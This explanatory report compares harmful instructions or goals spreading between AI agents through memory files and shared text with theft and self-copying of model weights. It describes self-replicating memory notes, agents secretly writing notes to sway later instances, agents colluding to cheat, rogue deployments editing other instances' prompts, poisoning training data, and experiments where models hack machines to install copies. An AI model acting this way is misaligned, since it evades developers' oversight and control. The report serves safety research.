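# AI risk from harmful instructions that spread between systems, compared with theft and self-copying of model weights

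## Weights, context and memory: what can carry a behaviour from one AI system to another

In context-borne spread, a behaviour passes from one AI system to another through text. The first system writes something, such as a message, a note in a memory file or a comment in shared code. The second system reads it, acts on it and passes it on. Nobody retrains either system or copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

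In many of the better-known scenarios of AI catastrophe, the decisive step comes when someone steals the model's weights from the developer, or the model copies itself to computers that the developer does not control. Harmful instructions that spread through context may be a few lines of text, and they can spread while the weights stay where the developer put them and run with the developer's permission.

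### What a model keeps between calls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of connections in a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts them using examples. Ordinary use afterwards applies what the model learned without changing the weights. Theft matters because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

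Everything else that shapes an answer arrives as context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model takes as input when it produces output. This includes the user's question, earlier messages, files, search results and the system prompt (standing instructions at the start).

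The model has no record of the conversation outside its context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a program calling Claude normally sends the whole history again with every request, and that the earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude. (A test feature lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for a short time.) Whoever assembles the context therefore decides what record the model has of earlier turns.

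A model without memory can still have a lasting disposition. The model draws its answer from a probability distribution P(answer | θ, c), where θ is the weights and c is the context. Training changes θ, while users change only c, which is gone when the call ends. If a program puts the same paragraph m into every context, each answer comes from P(answer | θ, m, the rest of c), and the model shows whatever tendency m produces for as long as the program keeps adding m. From outside, this tendency looks like a settled trait of the model, but inspecting θ would not reveal it, and deleting m removes it.

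*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, acknowledges that current models are "in some sense stateless". It argues that changing what they read might still be enough to give many of them a harmful propensity.

### Agents, memory and authority

Anthropic's short definition of an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, such as a web search or a command to run on a computer. The surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent can therefore take actions as well as answer questions, and each action may add text to the context that the user has never seen.

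By default, an agent's context does not outlast the session. *Context Lake* (2026), a proposal for shared agent memory, describes the context of a single run as invisible to other agents working at the same time. That would confine a stray instruction to the conversation in which it appeared. Developers have a good reason to give up this confinement, because agents without memory of earlier sessions repeat their mistakes. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), an agent with stored task specifications and settings completed 23 of 24 recurring business tasks, more than it did without memory. The design also packages the stored material so that one user can pass it to another.

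Persistent memory means files or databases that an agent writes and that software reads back into later contexts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical case. It begins each session with a fresh context and loads two kinds of file into it. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's conventions, and Claude writes notes to itself about the user's preferences, corrections and ongoing work. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first. The notes remain until Claude or the user edits or deletes them. Claude treats both kinds of file as context, and Anthropic warns that it does not guarantee that Claude will follow them strictly. OpenClaw, a popular framework for autonomous agents, inserts a file named SOUL.md into the system prompt itself, and the agent can rewrite that file.

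Models are supposed to give some text in their context more authority than other text. OpenAI's (2025) specification of how its models should behave ranks fixed root rules first, followed by system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and default guidelines. Tool results and quoted text come last and carry no authority unless something higher up grants it, so a model should not follow a command merely because it appears on a web page. Prompt injection occurs when this ordering fails and an agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. The ordering can fail because developers train it into the model, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

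### The channels

Text can move from one running copy of a model (an instance) to another, or from an instance to its own successor, by several routes:

- Direct messages. Agents that work as a team often have a tool for writing to one another.
- Shared code and workspaces. Agents on one project read files that other agents wrote. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) counts codebases and Slack workspaces as a form of long-term memory, whether or not anyone designed them as one.
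- Files loaded at start-up. A team usually shares its CLAUDE.md through version control, so a line that one person's agent adds can reach every colleague's agent.
- Retrieval databases. Software searches a store of documents or old emails and pastes the matching passages into the context.
- Web pages. One agent posts, and another fetches the page later.
- Summaries. When a context is nearly full, Claude Code has the model summarise the conversation and starts again from the summary together with the five files it used most recently. Helper agents likewise return a digest of their work to the agent in charge, often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.
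- Ordinary documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines personal assistants that have private memories and no means of contacting one another. Their users exchange reports and spreadsheets, and that is connection enough.

These routes differ in what does the copying. A retrieval database stores incoming text word for word, so the software reproduces it regardless of how any model responds to it. Summaries and handover notes are written by a model, which shortens and rephrases the text, so an instruction that depends on its exact wording may be lost. But a summary can also omit where a sentence came from, so a request in a stranger's document may reappear as an ordinary item on a to-do list.

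### A harmless example

Suppose Ana looks after a library's website with the help of an agent, and her colleague Ben has his own agent.

1. In the first session Ana's agent closes a report with a short poem about rivers. Ana replies that she likes it. The agent writes in its memory file: "End every report with a poem about rivers. Copy this note into any handover you write."
2. The next day Ana opens a new session, and the software loads the memory file. The agent has no trace of the earlier conversation, yet its report ends with a poem. Ana then asks for a handover document for Ben, who is taking over the events calendar. The agent writes one and includes the note.
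3. Ben asks his agent to read the handover. The agent saves the note along with the project's other conventions, and its first report to Ben ends with a poem about rivers.

The poem is the payload, meaning the behaviour the text causes other than its own copying. The note's second sentence makes the note a self-replicating instruction, one that causes the agent reading it to pass the same text to other agents or to its own later sessions. The note's move from Ana's agent to Ben's is one hop. If Ben's agent copies the note into a handover next week and a third agent adopts it, that is a second hop.

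The best time to stop the instruction was between the first session and the second, when the only copy was in a plain text file that Ana could open. Deleting one line would have removed it. After the handover, two people have to delete it, and neither has a reason to look for it.

The note could also have been checked on Ben's side, when his agent saved it. While it was a line in a document the agent had opened, it had no authority under an ordering like OpenAI's. Once the agent has copied it into a start-up file, later sessions receive it among their standing instructions, and in an OpenClaw-style agent it could arrive inside the system prompt. Its wording may not reveal that it came from someone else's document. A safeguard that inspects what an agent reads but ignores what it saves will miss this change in authority.

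### Four things that can spread

Discussions of "AI viruses" tend to run together several things that behave differently.

| What spreads | What it needs at the receiving end | How exact the copy is | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hardware able to run the model | Exact | Finding and shutting down every machine that holds a copy |
| Ordinary malware | A computer that will execute the program | Usually exact | Deleting the program and closing the hole it used |
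| Instructions | An agent that reads the text and complies | Exact or paraphrased, depending on the channel | Deleting the text from memory and shared files |
| Goals | An agent that takes the goal up and acts for it | Loose, since each agent can restate it | Finding every text that expresses the goal, in whatever words |

The hardest distinction to draw is between instructions and goals. Ben's agent follows a note about poems but need not favour poems in general, whereas an agent that adopts a goal will devise steps that no one wrote down for it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines mind viruses as ideas or goals that spread because the agents adopting them induce others to adopt them too. The study focuses on open persuasion between agents, which it distinguishes from attacks in which the software does the copying. Deleting a known sentence is a poor way to stop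 a goal from spreading, because the next agent may have worded the goal differently.

Real cases can combine several rows of the table. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a hybrid in which an installation script, in effect ordinary malware, overwrote the agent's SOUL.md with the spreading text. Redwood Research describes a combination that begins closer to the weights, in which an agent starts a rogue deployment (instances of the model that run without the developer's permission or oversight) and uses it to alter the memory files and system prompts of other instances. So a scenario from one group could be a stage in a scenario from the other.

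### Planted and spontaneous text

Who first wrote the text also matters. Planted text comes from an outside attacker or a researcher acting as one. The attacker in *Share-Borne AI Virus* controls one document that one assistant reads, cannot see any assistant's memory and does not choose the users' later tasks. Such an attacker can still try many wordings beforehand and release the one that spreads best.

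Text is spontaneous when nobody told the agent to write it, as with the note about poems. Redwood Research's 2025 post describes a more worrying hypothetical case, in which an AI that in some contexts dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare occasionally writes a note about this into a memory bank that humans cannot read, to influence later instances. The disposition is rare at release, but the shared memory makes it common. This is deployment-time spread of misalignment, where misalignment means a tendency to act against human intentions or values. Redwood called the risk speculative and knew of no clear concrete example. Since then, there has been a related episode. In July 2026, according to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated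 the episode on OpenAI's premises.

Text planted by an attacker has to enter the system through an input that a defender can monitor, such as incoming mail, web pages or documents from strangers. Monitoring inputs may not catch spontaneous text, because the developer's own agent writes it and may have read only harmless material. But no one has tuned spontaneous text to spread, so an experiment in which carefully optimised text spreads widely is good evidence about attacks and weaker evidence about accidents.

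### What the evidence has to settle

The danger depends first on whether such text travels over several hops, since reaching one agent is ordinary prompt injection. If each affected agent meets k others and passes the text to each with probability p, it produces pk new cases on average. The text multiplies if k is greater than 1/p, a threshold that Papadopoulos and colleagues give for their own experiments. If p is 0.2, for example, each agent must meet more than five others. This calculation assumes that p stays the same from hop to hop, which is far from certain when every agent rewords what it received.

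As a text spreads, an agent may keep the request to pass it on but drop the part that does damage, so that the text is harmless by the time it is common. An attacker can work around this. In one variant in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants send each document they write to the attacker's server, which puts an intact copy of the attack back in.

Present safeguards may not detect this kind of spread. Redwood Research is concerned partly because tests before release examine a model that has not yet accumulated months of notes from its own deployment, and testers may be unable to simulate the long chain of events that would produce those notes. Measures against weight theft do not fill this gap. In the river poems case, an alarm on the weights would never have gone off.

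## The arguments for expecting spread through weights and through text

An alarm on the weights guards against a person or the model itself copying the file. A harmful goal could spread through text without either happening, so the two groups of scenarios rest on different assumptions about what AI systems can do and where developers would lose control of them.

### Copies on outside computers

In the argument for spread through weights, someone obtains the weights, runs the model on computers the developer does not control, finds money or stolen hardware to keep it running, and withstands attempts by companies and governments to stop it. A thief can take these steps and use the model as a tool, or, in the self-copying version, the model takes them itself.

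*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights and grades a developer's defences on five levels. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems and letting fewer people access them.

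The large size of model weights helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer's network limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying the full model out would take about 28 hours, which gives someone time to notice. At the same rate, a four-kilobyte memory note would get out in under a millisecond. A limit on outgoing traffic can therefore slow the theft of weights, but it doesn't meaningfully slow the spread of harmful instructions as text.

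In 2024 researchers at METR analysed what could happen once a model was running outside anyone's control. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an aggregator's summary of the analysis, reports that such agents could earn significant revenue from existing scam markets and obtain graphics processors illegitimately. Authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down carefully hidden clusters of copies.

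Whether the copies multiply depends partly on what they earn, what they cost and how quickly the authorities shut them down. Suppose each copy earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and starting another copy costs s dollars. If the copies spend all their profit on expansion, their number grows by a fraction (r − c)/s each day. If the authorities shut down a fraction d of them each day, the population grows only while (r − c)/s is greater than d. For example, if each copy earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run and costs $200 to start, the number of copies grows by 5% a day, and they die out if the authorities shut down more than 5% of them a day. METR's finding about hidden clusters implies that d would be small. The earnings are harder to guess, because each new copy competes with the others for the same victims.

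A spreading text has no such budget to balance. The owner of each affected agent pays for the computing.

METR nevertheless gave lower priority to a specific evaluation threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adaptation and autonomy. This decision about what to measure does not show that METR thought the danger was small.

The motive for theft needs little explanation, but it is less obvious why a model would copy itself. One answer comes from fictional forecasts. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several scenarios in which AIs escape and replicate over the cloud. Its author is preparing another, in which a company's most advanced system escapes in October 2027 after discovering plans to shut it down and replace it with a safer version. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that developers train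 models to be very aggressive about solving the problem in front of them, or about convincing people that they have solved it, and more computing power helps with both. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A model trained this way could start extra copies of itself to get more computing power, without any wish for freedom or survival.

METR's latest statement on the subject comes from a pilot exercise in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the results, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments inside these companies, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against people actively trying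 to shut them down.

A rogue deployment inside the company is easier than the 2024 scenario because it runs on the company's own machines, so the model does not have to secretly copy out a terabyte of data, rent servers or launder money. It also keeps whatever access to code and colleagues the company has given its agents, which a model that escapes would lose. However, the company owns the hardware and can shut the deployment down. To preserve its aims past a shutdown, an agent would have to store them elsewhere, such as in a shared memory file.

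METR's report also left out "indirect undermining of human control", its term for behaviour that could prepare the way for a later AI takeover without directly seizing power. An agent that writes its goal into other instances' notes might well fit that description.

### A goal that starts in a few instances

Alex Mallen set out the context-borne case in two Redwood Research posts, published on 28 May 2025 and in May 2026. Mallen is concerned with "consistent adversarial misalignment", which means roughly that a model works against its developer across most of its deployment, not just in occasional conversations. Mallen argues that a model could leave training fairly well aligned and become misaligned in this way later, whereas the usual worry is that training produces such a model.

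The argument starts with a few model instances adopting a harmful goal. Redwood Research's 2026 post suggests that an unusually ambitious task might prompt this. An agent might consider drastic ways to succeed only when it is clearly working in the real world, where it can reach more computing power and influence more people. More speculatively, a capable model might adopt such a goal after reflecting on what it wants. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Mallen and from the same month, describes a more ordinary way this could start, in which a model that mainly wants to score well develops a more ambitious aim during large projects, possibly by chance.

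Even if this behavior is rare enough for testers to miss, it could still occur many times in deployment. Suppose an agent takes up such a goal in one session out of 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 sessions would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, while a deployment of ten million sessions would contain about 100 cases. This estimate favors the testers because it assumes that their sessions resemble real ones. If only real tasks of great scope trigger the goal, and the testers have no such tasks, they could run a million sessions without seeing it.

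A hundred cases in ten million would matter little if each ended with its session, but they might not. An agent that wants something to be true next year has a reason to recruit later instances, since it will probably not be running by then, whereas an agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to mind what they do. Mallen calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because the agents that hold them gain by getting more agents to pursue them. This creates a selection effect in which, of the stray aims that instances pick up, long-term ones are the most likely to end up in the notes.

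This step shows only that the competition between goals favours long-term ones, whether or not they are harmful. An agent devoted to conserving whales has the same reason to leave notes as one that wants power over the company. Mallen therefore needs the further premise that many long-term goals involving influence-seeking are dangerous, and supplies it in Redwood Research's 2025 post. The premise is plausible, because an agent that wants influence for almost any purpose may come into conflict with people who want to correct it. But it does not establish how often the goal that wins the competition is dangerous.

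The argument also assumes that the agent realizes it could serve its goal by writing to the memory file, and then does so. An agent can have a preference about what happens next year without thinking to record it in the file.

### Why developers would supply the memory

A goal needs a medium to spread through, and the argument that AI agents will have one, in the form of memory, is economic. Seth Herd (2025) made this argument in April 2025, nearly two months before Mallen's first post, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and an LLM is a large language model.) Herd defines memory as learning during deployment that lasts beyond a single session. People with dense anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, are not very employable for knowledge work. Herd argues that an agent that learns on the job would likewise have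 a large economic advantage over one that does not, so developers will build it.

Herd then argues that an agent with memory accumulates new beliefs and behaviours, and that its effective alignment may change as it does so. The weights may be exactly those that the developer tested, while the system acts on conclusions it has since stored in memory. This could happen in a single agent with a long memory, without bad intentions or transmission between agents.

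In Redwood Research's 2025 post, Mallen also considers other agents. Mallen distinguishes long-term memory, which persists across many tasks and perhaps the whole deployment, from working memory, which a narrow group of instances shares during one task. A bad note in working memory stays within the task where it arose. Long-term memory might be stored as text or as vectors, which are lists of numbers that come from the model's internal activity and that people cannot read directly.

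Online training is another possible route. The developer retrains the model every few days on recent code, conversations and events, so that it knows them without having them in context. According to Mallen, if the retraining consists of rewards based on human judgements of task performance, an instance has no straightforward way to send its successors a message, because people decide what the model learns. If the developer instead trains the model directly on records of what earlier instances wrote, any message in those records becomes part of the training data.

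The spread may be gradual or sudden, and accidental or deliberate. Mallen expects companies to handle accidental spread fairly well, because overseers will notice when agents misuse their memory by mistake. An agent that spreads its goal on purpose would try to evade the safeguards.

Besides the problem of rarity, testers cannot easily reproduce the history behind a real memory bank. A real bank holds the notes that later instances selected to keep, and an artificial bank of the right size would not have gone through that selection.

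### The most plausible route, and still an unlikely one

Redwood Research's 2026 post ranks this as "the most plausible route to consistent adversarial misalignment" for current AIs, but calls it "still quite unlikely right now".

The main alternative in the ranking is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals during training and hides them until it is free to act. Such a model has to avoid detection through most of its training and every audit, then correctly recognise when testing is over. In the deployment scenario, the model passes its tests honestly because it has nothing to hide until some instance takes up the goal, so the scenario could occur with a less capable model.

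Mallen still thinks spread through text is unlikely because current AIs are unreliable, poor at stealth and poor at long-term planning. An agent trying to convert other instances has to persist across many steps, and a clumsy attempt will attract attention. Developers are working to make AIs more reliable and better at planning. They aren't working to improve stealth, but it may improve along with general ability. Mallen expects the risk to grow as these weaknesses diminish and as companies let agents carry more information from one task to the next.

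The comparison with deceptive alignment doesn't account for monitoring during deployment. If a goal first appears in deployment, the model doesn't have to fool testers, but the agents that carry the goal still have to fool whoever monitors them. Much of the advantage disappears if a company watches its deployed agents as closely as it audited them. Mallen's ranking therefore depends on monitoring in deployment being weaker than testing before release. This is probably true at many companies, but it could change.

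Some spread might need no planning. An agent that reads a lot of text by a misaligned instance may continue in the same manner, even if the text never mentions the goal. In a related effect called subliminal learning, one model takes on another's disposition from material that seems unrelated to it. The need for stealth would not limit this kind of spread, because the misaligned instance would not be trying to hide anything. Mallen considers this possibility speculative and expects that anything current models spread this way would be unserious or would lead to behaviour that people notice.

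A company might argue that its next deployment should be safe because earlier deployments showed no attempts at this kind of spread and the next model is only somewhat more capable. Mallen grants that this argument has some force if the recent deployments resemble the coming one. But rising capability is the expected cause of the danger, and a company that raises capability step by step would make the same argument just before the step at which it fails. Mallen also doubts that the record will stay clean, and cites the period in 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X.

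Another reason for reassurance is that agents do not choose when they stumble into a harmful goal, so most attempts should come when success is impossible, and the company would catch some of these and be warned. Mallen replies that an agent with no good opportunity may not try, in which case most attempts would come when they could succeed. This reply works best for patient agents. As Mallen concedes in a footnote, an agent whose goal concerns only its present task cannot wait for a better moment and may risk getting caught. So the company may well get warnings, but mostly about less ambitious agents.

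### Whether selection among memories is too weak

The most serious objection to Mallen's case came from a critic in the online discussion of the 2025 post, who argued that training and deployment both select among possible motives, so their outcomes should be correlated. If a model can easily develop a scheming motive, training will probably produce it. Training with rewards also selects more strongly than a process in which agents write notes and keep the useful ones, and the critic expected selection among text memories to be more benign as well. On this view, if training produced no power-seeking values, they are very unlikely to emerge afterwards.

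The critic said the argument weakens under one condition, when the developer fought scheming very hard during training and not at all during deployment. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose one model in five has a character prone to scheming. Such a model has a 30% chance of developing a spreading harmful goal in deployment, and any other model has a 1% chance. Before anyone looks at the training record, the risk for a model picked at random is 6.8%.

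Now suppose that scheming shows up in training for 90% of the susceptible models and never for the rest. A developer who sees a clean record can be fairly sure the model is safe, and the risk falls to about 1.7%. But if the developer has trained so hard against visible scheming that only 30% of the susceptible models show it, a clean record is weak evidence of a safe model, and the risk falls only to about 5.3%. The example assumes that the extra training hides the tendency without removing it. Training that changed the model's character would lower the risk too, but the developer could not tell from the clean record alone which had happened.

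If the objection is right that deployment selects for the same things as training, the first faults to spread should be ones developers have already seen in training, such as careless work and cheating on tasks. The critic expected these in the near term, rather than a struggle for power. The July 2026 episode, in which OpenAI agents helped one another cheat, fits this prediction well. It also supports Mallen, because it shows that instances can pass a bad habit along in deployment, even though this habit was already familiar from training.

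A defender of the post replied that dangerous goals may arise from an especially ambitious task, from reflection or from an ideology, and not necessarily because they are simple or easy to find. Training may contain few occasions for any of these. The defender also argued that nothing a model does in a training exercise affects the world after the exercise ends, apart from the update to its weights. In deployment, its work survives and a later instance may continue the same project, so an agent in the middle of a long project has an obvious reason to care what its successors will want.

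The critic accepted that thinking about long-term consequences comes more naturally in deployment, but argued that this does not determine what spreads, because the benefits of long-term goals take longer to appear. If a company decides which memories to keep by reviewing them after six months, there are only two rounds of selection a year, while a note that helps with today's task can go through a round every day. Notes with quick benefits should therefore displace notes with slow ones. A long-term schemer could imitate the quick kind and wait, but the critic thought this no more natural in deployment than in training.

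This is a good argument against gradual selection. It is weaker against a single capable agent that sets out to convert the others, because deliberate persuasion does not need hundreds of rounds. The doubt there is whether an agent could do it, since it would need the planning and stealth that Mallen already thinks current models lack.

Another participant pointed out that deployment may run many lines of development in parallel. If copies of a model specialise for weeks or months on different work, they will drift apart, and one of them may drift somewhere bad. By the sum above, a company with 200 separate lines, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, should expect about two failures. These would be a limited problem by themselves, but the failure would become general if the bad copies could convert the good ones through text. However, this requires the lines to be connected, and the separation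 that lets them drift also makes it harder for them to infect one another.

The critic argued that the weights hold the model's character fixed, and so doubted that anyone could find a text memory that turned a current model into a schemer, even with a search much more adversarial than anything that happens naturally. Papadopoulos and colleagues have since run a search of that general kind. They had a language model rewrite candidate prompts over successive generations and kept those that spread best among coding agents. A text advocating AI supremacy over humans took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

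So the critic was too confident about models in general but, on this evidence, right about some of the stronger ones. The result also does not demonstrate scheming. In one run the study describes, the affected agents dropped their assigned work, sent aggressive messages and recorded their new allegiance in memory files that anyone could read. Harmless ideologies spread more readily than harmful ones, as one would expect from the critic's view of text memories. A search that rewards spreading also selects for it far more strongly than ordinary use of memory files does, so such texts should arise unprompted much less often.

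On balance, given the objection, a spontaneous harmful takeover of plain text memory seems improbable for well-trained models. The objection applies much less to an attacker, who can do the searching in advance. It may also fail if developers switch to memory that is not text, or let models keep learning in deployment. The critic conceded that other kinds of memory could be worse. On continual learning, the defender expected a model to be more likely to fake good behaviour when a weight update could change how it handles a project it is still working on.

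### How the scenarios compare

| | Theft of weights | Self-copying | Planted text | Goal that arises in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | A thief who can break in or recruit an insider | A model that can break security, earn money and run servers | An attacker who can word a text that agents will pass on | A model that can plan ahead and influence other instances, unless the spread is unplanned |
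| Resources | Hardware to run the model | Hardware and a steady income | One document or message | Shared memory, which the developer provides |
| Who must be fooled | The developer's security staff | Security staff, then cloud providers, banks and police | Filters on incoming material, and each agent that reads the text | Whoever monitors working agents, and perhaps each later instance |
| What is left to find | Access logs and a large outgoing transfer | The same, with payments and rented machines | Copies of the text in documents and memory | Notes in many wordings, some perhaps in memory that people cannot read |
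| What ends the episode | Recovering or disabling every copy, which may be impossible | Shutting down copies faster than they multiply | Deleting the text and blocking its return | Clearing the memory, provided the goal has not gone elsewhere |

The bottom row gives the main reason for reassurance about spread through text. If a model goes wrong through its memory, its developer still has the original weights and can start again from them. Starting again doesn't help a developer whose weights are on a stranger's computer. The row above it shows that spread through text may be harder to detect, because a theft happens at a particular time and place, while a goal that moves through notes may never produce a single event that could trigger an alarm.

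### Routes that combine weights and text

A rogue deployment could spread text. In a case from Redwood Research's 2026 post, rogue copies move into other systems and edit what other instances read. Those instances could be converted without knowing it, because the new instructions would appear to carry the developer's authority. Sandboxes and human review of code changes are meant to prevent this kind of movement, but Mallen notes that AIs are becoming better at getting past them.

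The same intruder could tamper with the inference servers, the machines that run the model for everyone else, instead of changing any text. It might add steering vectors, numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it computes an answer. In the notation used earlier, the answer would then come from P(answer | θ, c, v), where v is the added vector. An inspector who compared the stored weights with the original and read the whole context would find nothing wrong, because the vector is not stored in either.

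Text can also affect the weights when developers train on it. The welfare-minded AI in Redwood Research's 2025 post eventually has a strong enough goal to consider secretly poisoning the training data of future models. A milder version could happen by accident if agents' conversations reach the public web and a developer later collects them for training. Current models can already come up with this idea. In an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash told another that the concept of their moral standing would remain in future training data, and added, "We are seeding the next generation of models". Saying this accomplishes nothing by itself, and later training may weaken the effect of such passages on a model. But once a disposition is in the weights, deleting the text it came from no longer removes it.

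Someone who steals a model's weights could use them to develop messages that spread more effectively between AI agents. Finding such a message takes many trials, and trials on the developer's own service leave records and may lead to a ban. On a private copy, the thief can run as many trials as the hardware allows, then release the most effective message among the agents that companies run from the same weights.

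Mixed cases are harder to clean up. If a company shuts down a rogue deployment but does not check the prompts it edited, the goal survives in authorized instances. If the company restores the prompts while the deployment is still running, the deployment can edit them again.

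## Experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves

A model must complete several different tasks in sequence to copy itself onto outside computers, and failing at any of them ends the attempt. Researchers first tested these tasks separately, or gave the model access to the machine that would receive the copy. In 2026 they began publishing tests in which the model also had to break into that machine.

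### The task in parts

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into four parts:

- Obtaining computers, or the money to rent them.
- Obtaining the weights, which means copying them out of the place where the developer keeps them.
- Installing a copy on the new computer, with the software it needs to run.
- Persisting, so that the copy keeps running when people try to remove it.

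*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. This score is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would score about 50% if the attempts were independent.

RepliBench tested the four parts of self-replication only separately. This can make the whole task look easier than it is, since a model that succeeded at each part half the time would complete all four in about 6% of attempts, again assuming independence. Separate scores can also make the task look harder than it is, since a model whose weights are public has no need to steal them. Even so, the institute's own measure showed a clear rise in self-replication ability, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

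Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who began publishing their experiments in December 2024, tested instead whether AI systems could produce separate, running copies of themselves. In one of their later experiments, Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of attempts. But the researchers had given the model direct access to the receiving machine, so the experiment tested whether it could install a copy there without having to break in.

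### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research added a break-in to this kind of experiment. They put an agent on one machine and gave it a prompt naming a second machine, which ran a web application with a single deliberate flaw. The agent had to break into the second machine, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

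The Qwen models in the table copied themselves. They are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
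| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The study's headline figures leave out refusals, which is reasonable for measuring ability because a model trying to escape would not refuse its own plan. The last column, which includes refusals, is more relevant when a criminal is using a company's service, and there GPT-5.4 does worse than the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Refusals give less protection with open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

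The Claude models improved mostly at the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of the 37 runs it did not refuse, and ended up with six working copies. Opus 4.6 ended up with 29. The older models fell short mostly because they lacked skill at routine system administration. Developers want their models to have that skill, so the ability to self-replicate is likely to keep improving even if nobody trains for it.

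In the experiment that produced the 81% figure, Opus 4.6 installed a weaker model rather than a copy of itself, and the weaker model would have had to carry out the next break-in. For a model like Opus to escape in reality, someone or something would also have to get its weights out of Anthropic, which the experiment did not attempt.

Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make further copies. In repeated laboratory runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against the first machine in 19% of the runs it did not refuse, against the second in 9% and against the third in 6%. Each later stage started from a saved copy of an earlier success. Multiplied together, these rates imply that a chain with only one attempt at each machine would get past all three about once in a thousand times. Refusals would lower this rate, because copying the weights also copies the model's training to refuse. At the third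 stage, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs.

Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of self-copying outside the laboratory setup. The researchers started it once on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

The agent in that run also passed on the original prompt, which told each new copy to repeat the process. The prompt was therefore a self-replicating instruction, copied along with the weights that enabled the next machine to carry it out.

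### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Qwen3.5-122B needs two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), and Qwen3.6-27B was tested on one. Few internet-facing machines have such GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that have them and are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether a model could copy itself onto cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of self-copying but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence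 in simplified tests.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and small self-copying systems to be possible soon after. They expect such a system to spread slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to about a thousand in a month. To stop the growth, defenders would have to clear roughly a fifth of the affected devices every day, but few people check whether appliances such as ovens are affected.

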